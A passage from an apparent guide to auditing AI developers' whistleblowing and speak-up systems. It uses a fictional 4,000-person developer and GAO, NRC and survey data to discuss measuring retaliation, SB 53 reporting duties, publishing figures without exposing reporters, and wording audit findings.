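The officials said that people with a history of poor performance or conduct may be more likely to report. If that were the full explanation, reporters should have been disciplined much more often than their colleagues before they reported, but they were disciplined only slightly more often. However, the table cannot rule out problems that had begun but not yet led to discipline, as when an employee learns in March that she is under investigation and reports her manager in April.

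GAO also found that 66% of the 129 reporters were missing from the next year's staff list, compared with 9% of VA employees generally. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But GAO compared the reporters with the whole department and did not establish why anyone left.

GAO's 2020 report made the comparison somewhat fairer by separating probationary from permanent staff. In fiscal year 2018, agencies dismissed at least 10.1% of probationary employees who had filed whistleblower disclosures, compared with 1.1% of all probationary employees. For permanent staff, the figures were at least 2.9% and 0.3%. But GAO did not determine whether each dismissal came before or after the filing, so some people may have filed because they had lost their jobs. Counting only dismissals after a fixed starting date for each reporter avoids this problem.

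GAO gave those figures as "at least" because it could not match 18% of the complaints to staff records, so it calculated the lowest and highest rates that the missing people could produce. AI developers could usefully do the same. If the fictional developer found it had lost track of four of the 30 reporters it had counted as staying, its departure rate would be between 25% (10 out of 40) and 35% (14 out of 40).

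*Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) reports on Whistling While They Work 2, a survey of 17,778 people at 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. In 675 cases described by managers and governance staff, management was no more likely to treat reporters badly if they were already in a performance or disciplinary process. Bad treatment was most strongly linked to the seniority of the people the reporters accused. These results don't show whether people in such processes report more often than others.

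A researcher who loses confidence in her employer's approach to safety may report a concern and then resign because she no longer wants to work there. Skilled AI staff can often find another job quickly, so a high departure rate among reporters is weaker evidence of punishment at an AI developer than at a hospital. The auditor should check what happened before each resignation. Normal pay rises and good ratings up to the last day make it more likely that the person left by choice, while a resignation a month after a sudden bad rating needs an explanation.

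Witnesses are a useful comparison because they usually knew about the same problem. If 25% of reporters left but only 12% of witnesses did, knowing about the problem would not explain the gap well. Similar rates would be ambiguous, because managers can punish witnesses too. A board should also be concerned if reporters left out of disillusionment, since the speak-up system has also failed if they resigned because nobody acted on their concerns.

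At AI developers, managers are likely to know about many safety concerns before anyone formally reports them, because staff often argue about a concern with their team first. Suppose an engineer objects to a launch in March, her manager lowers her rating in June, and she makes a formal report in July. If the auditor uses July as the starting date, he will match the engineer with colleagues who also had low ratings in June. She will then seem to fare no worse than they do, because the matching hides the drop in her rating. The auditor should instead start from March and match on her last rating before then. He will need launch reviews and chat threads to find the date of the first objection. If he can't find it, he can repeat the calculation with the rating from a year earlier.

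**Teams that suffer together.** A manager who does not know who made a report may take it out on everyone, or the developer may close the team. Colleagues on the same team would then do badly too, and comparing the reporter with them would hide the damage. Suppose the 24 departures among the 200 matched colleagues were split like this:

| Group | People | Left within 12 months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
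| Named reporters | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Matched colleagues on the same teams | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Matched colleagues on other teams | 120 | 8 | 7% |

Most of the gap now seems to be a difference between teams. Either people were already leaving the teams that the reports came from, or conditions on those teams got worse after the reports. Departure rates for the same teams in the year before would help show which. If they were already near 20%, the auditor should look into why those teams lose so many people, and the reports may well have been about the same problem.

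### What happened to reporters elsewhere

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) is the study closest in design to this matched comparison. It examined employees who sued under the US False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government and keep part of any money recovered. The data come from the lawsuits, which give only the employees' side. Among 897 employees who had first reported internally, 37% said the company had fired them, and about a fifth described no retaliation.

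The researchers then paired 86 of the whistleblowers with 86 colleagues who had held similar jobs at the same companies, and compared both groups before and after the lawsuits. Whistleblowing reduced incomes by 7.3% to 8.6%, or roughly $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the loss was still there ten years later. The loss fell on rank-and-file staff and middle managers. The researchers found no increase in bankruptcies or divorces.

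Dey and colleagues had no pay records, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. This measure is crude because someone who takes a large pay cut but stays in the same house may show no loss. They also could not tell whether the matched colleagues knew about the fraud or differed from the whistleblowers in personality. A developer has real pay data, which solves the first problem but not the other two.

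The study's career histories are more encouraging than the income figures. Of 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, 52% found a next job that was as good or better, 10% found a worse one and 21% became self-employed. But the average gap before the next job was 1.1 years. A developer that stops following reporters when they leave will miss this lost salary, which could be their largest cost.

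People who sue are probably worse off than typical hotline users, because a concern that the company resolves seldom reaches a court. They also have a chance of compensation. Dey and colleagues estimate an average expected reward of about $140,000, which largely offsets the lost income. Most AI staff would lack that chance, including an engineer who reports a reckless but lawful launch.

Brown's survey covers more ordinary cases. Of its 5,055 reporters, 17.6% said they suffered no repercussions. About half (48.8%) described at least one formal repercussion, such as a poor appraisal or a missed promotion, and 81.6% described informal ones. Stress, isolation and reduced performance at work were the most common, and few of these would appear directly in HR data.

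The finding about performance makes ratings harder to interpret. If a reporter spends weeks answering an investigator's questions and sleeping badly, her output may fall, and a manager who records this truthfully is not retaliating. The lower rating still leaves the reporter worse off for speaking up. The developer could avoid this by reducing her targets for the period, as it might for someone on jury service.

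Brown cautions that the sample was probably not representative, because most of the organisations already took whistleblowing seriously. Three quarters of the reporters still worked for the employer they described, so the survey will have missed many people who lost their jobs. Both would make reporting look safer than it is.

The nearest parallel for technical disagreements at AI developers is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff can file formal objections to its decisions. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting. A quarter thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. The survey had no comparison group, and people with bad experiences may have been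 more likely to respond, but the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews.

No employer appears to publish a matched comparison of this kind. The NRC has come closer than most. According to Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, it circulated a 100-page study of reprisal among its staff in January 2018. For NASA, *Chapter 305* of the federal code on space programmes provides for a yearly report to Congress on staff concerns. The report must state whether anyone "was disciplined as a result of a concern having been raised". This could refer to the person who raised the concern or the person who caused it, which would have opposite implications. GAO did the analysis for VA from outside in 2018. Seven years later, GAO's *VA Should Assess Data and Monitor Settlement Agreements to Better Ensure Protections*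 (2025) still recommended that VA assess its retaliation data.

### OpenAI's check after closure

OpenAI has a simpler follow-up than a matched comparison. Under its policy, the company "may reach out" to reporters 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. This applies to certain kinds of misconduct report, including retaliation, discrimination and harassment. AIWI highlights these checks as an important part of the policy's new timetable. The word "may" leaves each check to the company's discretion, and the policy describes no such check for people who raise AI safety concerns.

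An early check can catch things that HR data would miss, such as colleagues who have stopped talking to the reporter. It comes too soon for most decisions about her career. Suppose the fictional developer adopted the same check, decided ratings in December, and set pay and share grants in February. An engineer whose case took the median 24 days would have this timetable:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
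| She makes her report | 1 March |
| The case closes | 25 March |
| The developer checks on her | 24 April to 9 May |
| Her manager decides her rating | December |
| The developer sets her pay and new shares | February |

She could truthfully answer in May that nothing had happened, then receive a poor rating in December. If reports arrived evenly through the year, only 15% to 19% of reporters would have had an annual rating between the report and the check. The six-month comparison, on 1 September, would also come before her December rating, so the auditor needs the later comparisons.

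Equity further complicates the timing. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages, and people who leave early lose the rest. If new staff receive no shares until their first anniversary, dismissing a reporter in her eleventh month costs her far more than dismissing her in the thirteenth. A reporter who has decided to resign may wait for the next vesting date, so her departure could fall outside the 12-month window. The 24-month comparison would include many of these departures, and the auditor should check that reporters and their matches had similar vesting dates.

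A developer could keep the early check and repeat it after the next rating and the next pay round. The EEOC's retaliation guidance lists both proactive follow-up and a review of employment actions as promising practices. People who report AI safety concerns should get the same checks as other reporters, because a manager whose launch they delayed has as much reason to resent them as a manager they accused of harassment.

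### Protecting the people on the list

Nobody can follow the careers of anonymous reporters, who made 16 of the fictional developer's 36 reports this year. They may have fared worse than named reporters, if they chose anonymity because they had more to fear, or better, because they are harder to punish. The auditor should not try to identify them to complete the data. If the hotline allows two-way messages, as OpenAI's does, a handler can ask there after 12 months whether anything has happened to them since they reported. Many anonymous reporters never return to read their messages, so the answers will be incomplete.

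For named reporters, the main danger is that someone will see the list of their names. A manager who saw it before a promotion round could use it as a blacklist. Even a request for the personnel files of 40 reporters would reveal to the HR department who had reported.

The safest arrangement is to divide the work. The compliance team gives the names and dates to an analyst who answers to a board committee and works in internal audit or at an outside firm. HR gives the same analyst records for all 4,000 staff, so HR does not learn who made reports. The analyst joins the two sets, replaces names with codes and keeps the key separately. Compliance should not run the comparison alone, because the results reflect on how well it protected people. Business News reports that the Australian research also recommends separating key whistleblowing roles and giving investigators independence.

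The two sets of records need a common identifier. GAO found that VA could not compare information across its systems because of missing employee and case numbers. A developer that adds a coded staff number to each case at intake will avoid this problem. It should also tell staff that it tracks reporters' outcomes, why it does so, and when it will delete the data, because a secret list of people who complained would cause alarm if discovered.

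Results can identify reporters even without names. If a table shows that one reporter on a team of eight received a lower rating, the manager who gave the rating knows who reported. OpenAI's policy for EU countries restricts sharing any information that could reveal a reporter's identity, even indirectly, and an auditor could reasonably apply that standard everywhere. One workable rule is to leave out any group with fewer than 10 reporters. With 40 reporters in total, that rules out most breakdowns by team, so the analyst should take any worrying pattern on a single team to the board committee in private.

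Frequent updates create a similar risk. If one quarter's figures show that 10 of 40 reporters have left, and the next quarter's show that 11 have, anyone who knows who has just left can guess that the person had made a report. Yearly figures make that guess much harder.

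## Reporting the figures to boards, regulators and the public

A figure that is safe to show a board committee may identify a reporter if the whole company can read it, so a developer has to decide who receives which figures. Company promises and California law already determine part of this.

### What directors and reporters receive

Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on reports of RSP noncompliance and may tell the public about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Its policy does not specify what a board update contains, so either a one-line count or a full account of each case would satisfy it. A director who wants closure times or retaliation claims therefore has to ask for them.

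The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "large frontier developers" to let certain employees anonymously report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own transparency rules. These developers are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A risk is catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Many of the AI safety concerns in a developer's log would not meet that threshold.

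The person who made the report must receive a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. An auditor can check this by counting the updates in the file. A concern that has been open for 200 days should have six.

Officers and directors must see the disclosures and the company's responses at least once a quarter. This duty covers the cases themselves, so a developer could comply without calculating any rates. When there are few cases, presenting them individually is better than reporting rates. The fictional developer receives an average of 2 AI safety concerns a quarter, and about one quarter in seven would have none by chance. Directors would learn very little from a percentage change between quarters, but they have time to read two cases.

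If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer has no duty to share the case with that person. The law does not expressly forbid sharing it, so the developer needs its own rule against doing so. Totals can also reveal the case. If an accused executive's papers list one case and a colleague's list two, the executive can discover the missing case by comparing the two. The developer can avoid this by leaving totals and case numbers out of the quarterly papers and sending the case about the executive separately.

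In its January 2026 review of OpenAI's policy, AIWI found no performance indicators and no commitment to report regularly on the speak-up system to the board, staff or public. It also found no commitment to the quarterly sharing that SB 53 requires, and no separate route for cases about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things in practice, as AIWI acknowledges, and the legal duties apply whatever the policy contains.

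Anthropic's directors could receive two overlapping lists of reported breaches, one for its Frontier Compliance Framework and one for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic uses the framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so a breach of the compliance framework could break the law, while a breach of the RSP alone might not. A skipped safety test could breach both, and a director who added the two lists together would count that report twice.

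### Who counts as a covered employee

The California Legislature limited the anonymous process to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deadly loss of control over a model and harmful theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

Nobody yet knows how many people SB 53's definition covers. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it could cover much of the staff, since anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of weights. It could also cover only the few safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. Either reading excludes contractors, unless a court treats some of them as employees. According to San Francisco Public Press, early drafts of the bill included every employee, contractor, board member and officer, and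 amendments in September 2025 narrowed the group.

The choice changes both the numerator and the denominator of a reporting rate. Suppose three of the fictional developer's eight AI safety concerns were serious enough for SB 53. One came from a specialist in catastrophic risk and two from engineers on other technical teams.

| Who the developer treats as covered | People | Qualifying reports | Reports per 100 |
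|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in catastrophic risk | 60 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Everyone who works on models or products | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2 |
| All staff | 4,000 | 3 | 0.08 |

The highest rate is more than 20 times the lowest. A developer that chose the narrowest reading would appear to have the most outspoken staff, despite leaving out two of the three concerns. It should therefore state how many people it treats as covered and also give a rate for all staff.

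Anonymity makes the calculation harder, because the developer cannot tell whether an anonymous reporter is a covered employee. If it counted all three reports but divided by the 60 specialists, the rate would be 5 per 100. Requiring reporters to prove that they are covered would fix the calculation but weaken their anonymity. LawAI warns that restricting access to the channel leaves fewer possible authors for each report, and notes that the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify the reporter. OpenAI seems to avoid the problem because its policy lets any employee use the anonymous channel for these concerns. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company treats everyone as covered.

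### The Attorney General's yearly report

From 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' disclosures. It will be the first regular official count of concerns raised by AI developers' staff under this law, and it will be easy to misread.

The report has to include only disclosures the Attorney General has reviewed. If the fictional developer's three qualifying concerns stayed inside the company and a fourth employee went to the state, the official total would rise by one. On a strict reading, the report also leaves out employees who are not covered, even though California's general whistleblower law protects them when they report a breach of SB 53. The California Legislature did not say whether the report must break the total down by developer or give headcounts, so readers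 may not be able to calculate a rate.

Outsiders also cannot check the total against the files, because these disclosures are exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or a reporter's confidentiality. If only two or three people come forward in the first year, the Attorney General may be able to publish little more than a total. A total of zero could have several explanations, including that staff prefer internal channels or have never heard of this one.

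Adding up figures from several states will not help much, because the same concern could count in New York but not in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York relies on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI staff, according to San Francisco Public Press, and LawAI notes that this law covers contractors and significant harm to even one person.

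### What developers have published

AIWI keeps a public tracker of how open six AI developers are about their speak-up systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. As of June 2026, AIWI had credited only OpenAI with making its policy and system public, and none of the six published outcomes. The tracker covers only openness, so a company could score well even if the outcomes it published were very poor.

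AIWI treats publishing the policy as the minimum and publishing outcomes as the goal. The table lists the outcome evidence AIWI suggests, what the fictional developer could offer, and what a reader would need to interpret it.

| What AIWI asks for | What the fictional developer has | What a reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received and resolved | 36 received, 30 closed | The channels that feed the log |
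| Outcomes and corrections | 12 upheld | The standard of proof, and what changed |
| Retaliation complaints | 1 in its own records, 6 people across all sources | Which sources someone searched |
| Share of reporters who left | 25% within 12 months | The 12% among matched colleagues |
| Anonymous share over time | 44% this year | Earlier years under the same rules |
| Reporters' satisfaction, and appeals | Nothing yet | How many reporters answered |
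| Staff awareness and trust | Nothing yet | The survey's wording and response rate |
| Reviews of the system and improvements made | Nothing yet | Who carried out the review |

The tracker is a snapshot, so anyone who quotes it should first check each developer's later risk reports, transparency pages and securities filings. Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a convenient place for speak-up figures, since the company publishes one every three to six months. Its list of required contents does not mention counts of staff concerns, though it has a catch-all for other considerations relevant to the risk analysis.

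Anthropic states in its Transparency Hub that it sent 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. The Hub's paragraph on staff reporting channels has no numbers. The child-safety figures show that the company can count and publish reports regularly, but they don't settle whether it should do so for staff concerns, because they are about users and a total in the thousands is too large to identify anyone.

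Publication is more common elsewhere. AIWI quotes a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. If each of the six AI developers had a 54% chance of publishing, there would be about a 1% chance that none of them did. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in law, company age and company size could explain it. Some of the Dutch companies may also have published only a single total, which is far less than AIWI wants.

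Microsoft, a large company that builds AI, gave both a count and a rate in its 2018 memo on sexual harassment complaints, but it wrote the memo for its staff, not the public.

### Whether to publish

The main argument for publishing the figures is that without them, outsiders can judge only a company's policy, which may be excellent even if managers ignore it. Outcome figures would give regulators and job applicants better evidence of how the company handles concerns, and an engineer deciding whether to report could see how often it had upheld concerns like hers. AIWI adds that any company that takes its system seriously will already have the data, so publishing it would take little extra work.

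That last point is mostly right about cost, but the benefit is less certain. The research AIWI cites is about the value of good reporting systems and does not test whether publishing the results makes staff trust a system more. If a developer announced that a quarter of the staff who reported concerns had left within a year, it might well frighten others who were thinking of reporting. Even so, staff who hear about departures through gossip will probably imagine something worse than they would if they saw the figure with a proper comparison.

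Companies have resisted openness about whistleblowing before. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. One unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that developers also feared whistleblowers would drag them into public disputes.

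Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold a count, because a number such as 36 doesn't reveal how a model works. It is a better reason to edit case summaries, since "we repeated the biological weapons test with a new method" might tell a competitor or an attacker something useful. AIWI argues that publishing policies gives away no secrets, but that argument doesn't fully apply to descriptions of outcomes.

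A more serious worry is that the first developer to publish would invite a misleading headline such as "36 whistleblowers at AI company", while rivals that published nothing would avoid one. If the developer logged concerns from every channel, its number would be higher still, so the company with the most thorough records would look worst. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing on definitions and publishing on the same day.

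Publishing figures also carries legal risk. A lawyer for a dismissed engineer would quote the departure rate, and a "substantiated" safety concern could help show that the company knew about a danger before it caused harm. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. A company that announced "no safety concerns this year" when it had counted only formal reports of RSP breaches would risk violating that rule. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it is sensible to print the counting rules next to the count.

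The strongest objection to reporting these figures is that they can identify people. The risk is greatest for the AI safety concerns that outsiders most want to know about, because there are so few of them.

### Publishing without exposing reporters

Grouping small counts helps only if readers cannot work out the exact numbers. The fictional developer might publish "fewer than 10" AI safety concerns instead of 8. If it also published the total number of reports (36) and the number on other subjects (28), readers could subtract to get 8. It would also have to group one of those figures, for example by giving the number of reports on other subjects as "25 to 34".

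Totals over several years protect reporters and reduce the effect of chance. Suppose the developer received 6, 10 and 8 AI safety concerns in three successive years. The upper end of the 95% interval is a little over twice the lower end for the total of 24, compared with more than four times for the final year's 8 alone.

The three-year periods should not overlap. If the total fell from 24 to 21 the next year, the newest year must have had three fewer concerns than the year that dropped out. Anyone who remembered that the dropped year had 6 could work out that the newest had 3. Separate three-year blocks prevent this, but they can delay bad news for up to three years, so the board still needs yearly figures.

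An outside auditor can vouch for information that the public cannot see. Anthropic has designed such a process for its Risk Reports, in which external reviewers receive a version with few or no redactions and publish their views on the analysis, including whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on the company's business to survive. Anthropic commits to a full review only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

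The same arrangement would suit speak-up figures. The auditor would read the files, test the counts and publish a short statement of what she checked and whether the grouped figures give a fair picture. Developers would have to volunteer for the audit, because lawmakers removed third-party auditing from SB 53 before it passed, San Francisco Public Press reports.

A workable division for a developer of 4,000 people would be:

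| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The reporter | Monthly news of the case and of any action |
| Officers and directors | Each SB 53 disclosure and response every quarter, except cases in which they stand accused |
| A board committee | Every AI safety concern with its age and outcome, and yearly figures with their intervals |
| An outside auditor | Any file she asks for, under a duty of confidentiality |
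| Regulators | Whatever the law requires, with the counting rules attached |
| Staff and the public | Grouped counts, multi-year totals, the counting rules and the auditor's statement |

### How targets distort the figures

Once a board or the public watches a figure, managers have a reason to improve it, and they can often do so more easily by changing the records than by changing how the company works. Report volumes, substantiation rates and retaliation claims can all move in the desired direction without any improvement in how staff raise concerns or how the developer handles them.

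| Target | How people can meet it on paper | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reports | Managers settle concerns "informally" and log nothing | Compare the log with a staff survey and a sample of launch reviews |
| More reports | Handlers split cases, or count questions as reports | Recount by event, and separate inquiries |
| Faster closure | Handlers close cases early or refer them elsewhere | Read the fastest closures and look for reopened cases |
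| Higher substantiation rate | Handlers uphold trivial points or use "insufficient information" | Independent readers decide the same files again |
| Lower substantiation rate | Investigators demand near certainty | The same readers, using the written standard of proof |
| No retaliation claims | Intake staff file them as performance disputes | Match the log against HR, legal and court records |
| Fewer departures among reporters | Managers delay dismissals until the 12 months are over | Follow reporters for 24 months |

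Splitting or merging reports can inflate the substantiation rate. The fictional developer upheld 12 of 30 closed reports, or 40%. If a handler split one upheld report into three upheld allegations, the rate would become 14 out of 32, or 44%. If the handler instead merged four rejected reports about the same launch into one, it would become 12 out of 27, also 44%. Splitting would raise the year's total to 38 reports and merging would lower it to 33, so a handler could choose whichever suited the volume target. An auditor who recounts the cases by event, using the same rule for upheld and rejected reports, will find both changes.

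A deadline for closing cases visibly affects when handlers close them. Suppose a developer sets a 30-day target, and over the following year handlers close eight cases on days 28 to 30 and none on days 31 to 33. If a case were equally likely to close just before or just after the deadline, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The pattern might only mean that people work harder as a deadline approaches, which is the purpose of the target. The auditor should read the eight files to check whether investigators had interviewed the witnesses and answered the concern, or had closed the case only because the deadline had arrived.

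A board can also reduce the temptation to distort these figures by leaving them out of bonus calculations, especially for the head of compliance, who controls how handlers record cases. If it wants a target, it should choose one an outsider can verify from the files, such as the share of closed AI safety concerns in which the decision-maker gave written reasons. Handlers could meet that target with empty reasons, but the auditor would read them and could notice.

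## Combining the figures into an audit finding

An auditor at the fictional developer now has about a dozen figures, nearly all with more than one possible explanation. Reading them together helps, because an explanation that fits one figure often conflicts with another. She then has to decide how much to claim in writing.

### What prosecutors ask about hotline data

US prosecutors can judge a company's speak-up system using the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). It helps them decide how to resolve a criminal case against a company and how large a penalty to seek. Companies can also use it to predict how prosecutors would judge them, as Good, Dunn and Wykowska (2024) explain in *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. The fictional developer would have poor answers to several of its questions about hotlines.

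| What prosecutors ask | The developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Has anyone used the hotline? | Yes, it and the web form brought in 36 reports this year |
| Does the company test whether staff know about it and feel comfortable using it? | No |
| Does the company apply timing metrics? | Yes, but its median of 24 days leaves out open cases |
| Does it analyse reports for patterns? | Only since the auditor separated AI safety concerns from the rest |
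| Does it test the hotline, for example by tracking a report from start to finish? | No |

The guide contains no pass marks. The U.S. Department of Justice describes its questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula", and tells prosecutors to consider whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith, and whether it works in practice. A developer could have a hotline, a deadline and a dashboard and still have a programme that does not work in practice.

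The department's prosecutors also ask whether compliance concerns have ever led a company to stop or change a deal. An auditor could usefully ask an AI developer the same about its launches.

The guide has limits for this purpose because prosecutors start from a suspected crime, whereas many AI safety concerns involve no breach of law. Prosecutors also assess the programme as it was at the time of the offence. A developer should therefore keep dated copies of its figures, because a log that handlers have since updated can't show what the board knew before a launch.

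### Five questions in order

The auditor should check first whether the counts are complete, because a gap there distorts everything after it. If managers settle the easy concerns themselves and log only the hard ones, for example, the developer's cases will look slow and contentious. At the fictional developer, the answers are:

1. **Are the counts complete?** No. The log takes only hotline and web reports, and the retaliation claim was in HR's records. The 36 reports are a minimum.
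2. **Is volume unusual?** The rate of 0.9 per 100 employees is ordinary for organisations that log only those two channels, though it would be low for one that logged everything. It doesn't justify a finding. The 8 AI safety concerns have no benchmark.
3. **Where do cases stall?** Half of the safety concerns are open, compared with 2 of the 28 other reports. If the six open cases had fallen at random among all 36, four or more would be safety concerns only about 1% of the time. The developer also went ahead with four launches or training runs before it had answered a concern about them.
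4. **What do the outcomes mean?** A substantiation rate of 40% is unremarkable, and four closed safety concerns are too few for a useful rate. The files reveal more, including that a vice president accepted a risk.
5. **What happened to reporters?** The single claim in the developer's own records says little, since a wider search found six people alleging retaliation. Reporters left at about twice the rate of matched colleagues, but much of that gap may come from their teams.

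### Patterns across several figures

Nuclear regulators have long recommended reading such figures together. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests comparing the concerns that staff raise internally with those they take to the regulator, and doing the same for retaliation complaints. It also suggests tracking the share of concerns raised anonymously and the backlog of concerns, but warns that "no single indicator is sufficient in itself". The NRC based this advice on inspections, successful programmes and discussions with people in the industry, and did not report testing how well the indicators predict problems.

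The table applies the same approach to an AI developer. The leading explanation is the one to test first, and it will sometimes be wrong.

| Pattern | Leading explanation | Main rival | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few reports, most of them upheld | Staff report only what they can prove | Few problems, and staff who report them well | Survey staff about concerns they held back, and read the reports that intake turned away |
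| Rising volume, steady closure time | Investigators have kept up | Slow cases are still open and missing from the median | Count the open cases and their ages |
| Many anonymous reports, no retaliation claims | Reporters hide their names because they expect punishment | Staff trust the anonymous channel, and managers treat reporters well | Compare divisions, and ask anonymous reporters through the hotline |
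| Safety concerns stall while workplace cases close quickly | Nobody has clear authority to decide safety concerns | The concerns need new experiments | Find the last real work in each open file, and the launch date |
| No retaliation claims, many departures among reporters | Reporters leave instead of complaining | Their teams were already losing people | Compare colleagues on the same teams, and read exit interviews |
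| Few internal reports, many complaints to regulators | Staff distrust the internal channel | One public incident prompted the complaints | Search for earlier internal versions of each complaint |

For the second pattern, the auditor can check the figures against each other with Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

**average number of open cases = reports per day × average days a case stays open**

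The fictional developer's closed cases took 32 days on average. At 36 reports a year, it should have about three cases open at any time, but it has six. If six is typical, the true average is about 61 days. If reports double and the true closure time stays the same, the number of open cases should also double. A much larger rise would suggest that the reported closure time leaves out the slow cases.

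In the third pattern, the absence of retaliation claims means less as the share of anonymous reports rises. In NAVEX's data, organisations with 2,500 to 9,999 employees have both the highest shares of anonymous reports and the lowest substantiation rates, so a developer with 4,000 staff that shows this combination may just resemble others of its size.

### What the incident back-check adds

The figures so far don't show whether staff report most of the safety problems they notice or only a few. The back-check of 12 past incidents suggests under-reporting, because staff had noticed 8 of the incidents before the developer found out, but only 3 of the 12 had an earlier report in the log.

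Comparing two hypothetical developers shows how strong this evidence is. A healthy one logs 80% of the problems its staff notice, and a quiet one logs 30%. The chance of finding exactly 3 of 8 problems logged is about 1% at the healthy developer and 25% at the quiet one, so the result is about 28 times as likely at the quiet one.

That ratio overstates the case, because the back-check leaves out problems that the developer fixed early. Two of this year's closed safety concerns led to a change. If each change prevented an incident, the result becomes 5 out of 10, which is only about 4 times as likely at the quiet developer as at the healthy one. If four changes had prevented incidents, the result would be 7 out of 12, which is nearly twice as likely at the healthy developer. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of early fixes before she writes that most safety problems go unreported.

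She can already write that five warnings are missing from the log, only one of them because of fear. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), a procedure for inspecting nuclear plants, counts repeated cases of this kind against a plant. It also warns that a part of an organisation that identifies no problems of its own may have the wrong threshold for identifying them.

### Two versions of the finding

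Both findings below use correct figures from the fictional developer.

| | Overclaimed | Properly worded |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | Staff are afraid to raise AI safety concerns, and managers drive out those who do. | The developer went ahead with four launches or training runs before answering AI safety concerns about them. Three of those concerns are still open. Its log also missed five warnings about past incidents. |
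| **Evidence** | Only 8 safety concerns, 44% of reports anonymous, one retaliation claim, and 25% of reporters gone within a year | Four case files, the launch calendar, and interviews about 12 incidents |
| **Confidence** | High | High for the four decisions and five warnings. Moderate that staff under-report safety problems generally. Low that fear is the main reason. |
| **What would change it** | A survey that found little fear, or similar departure rates on the same teams | A written answer dated before one of the launches, or a list of several problems that reports had helped to fix early |

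The overclaimed version treats four ambiguous figures as if they confirmed each other. Weak figures together make a strong case only if they would be unlikely to occur together under the rival explanations. The auditor also has evidence against the claim that managers drive reporters out, because 20% of their colleagues on the same teams left too.

The properly worded version gives each claim its own level of confidence. Otherwise, a board might reject the whole finding because the evidence on fear is thin, or accept a claim about fear because the evidence on launches is strong. This version also avoids calling any of the launches dangerous, because the auditor knows that the developer had not answered the concerns but not whether those concerns were right.

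A board can act on the finding without waiting for the survey. It can have someone decide the three open cases and require a written answer to any open safety concern before the next launch.

### Records to request next

The auditor should start with the records most likely to change the finding:

- **Approvals and review threads for the four launches or training runs.** Someone may have answered a concern there without updating the case log.
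- **Problems that the developer fixed early because of a report.** As few as four would weaken the case for general under-reporting.
- **Managers' and HR's notes of safety concerns from the past 18 months.** NRC inspectors look back over the same period when they follow up signs of fear, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021).
- **The vice president's written acceptance of the risk**, and the rule on who may accept a risk of that size.
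- **Files on the six people who alleged retaliation and the ten reporters who left.** For each dismissal, the NRC's 2005 guidance suggests checking whether the supervisor showed unnecessary urgency and whether the action fits earlier performance assessments.
- **Departure rates on the reporters' teams in the year before the reports.**
- **Investigations into the causes of the 12 incidents, and any safety culture assessments from the past five years.** The NRC's own assessment teams ask for both kinds of document.

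Records can't show why people stayed silent, so she will also need interviews. The NRC's 2021 procedure recommends focus groups of 8 to 12 people, chosen at random from the same work group, with supervisors in separate sessions. It suggests speaking to 10% to 20% of each work group, or continuing until people stop adding anything new. Covering all 1,500 technical staff would mean speaking to at least 150 people, so the auditor should begin with the teams where the five warnings went missing. One small focus group would be enough to start with for a team of 50.

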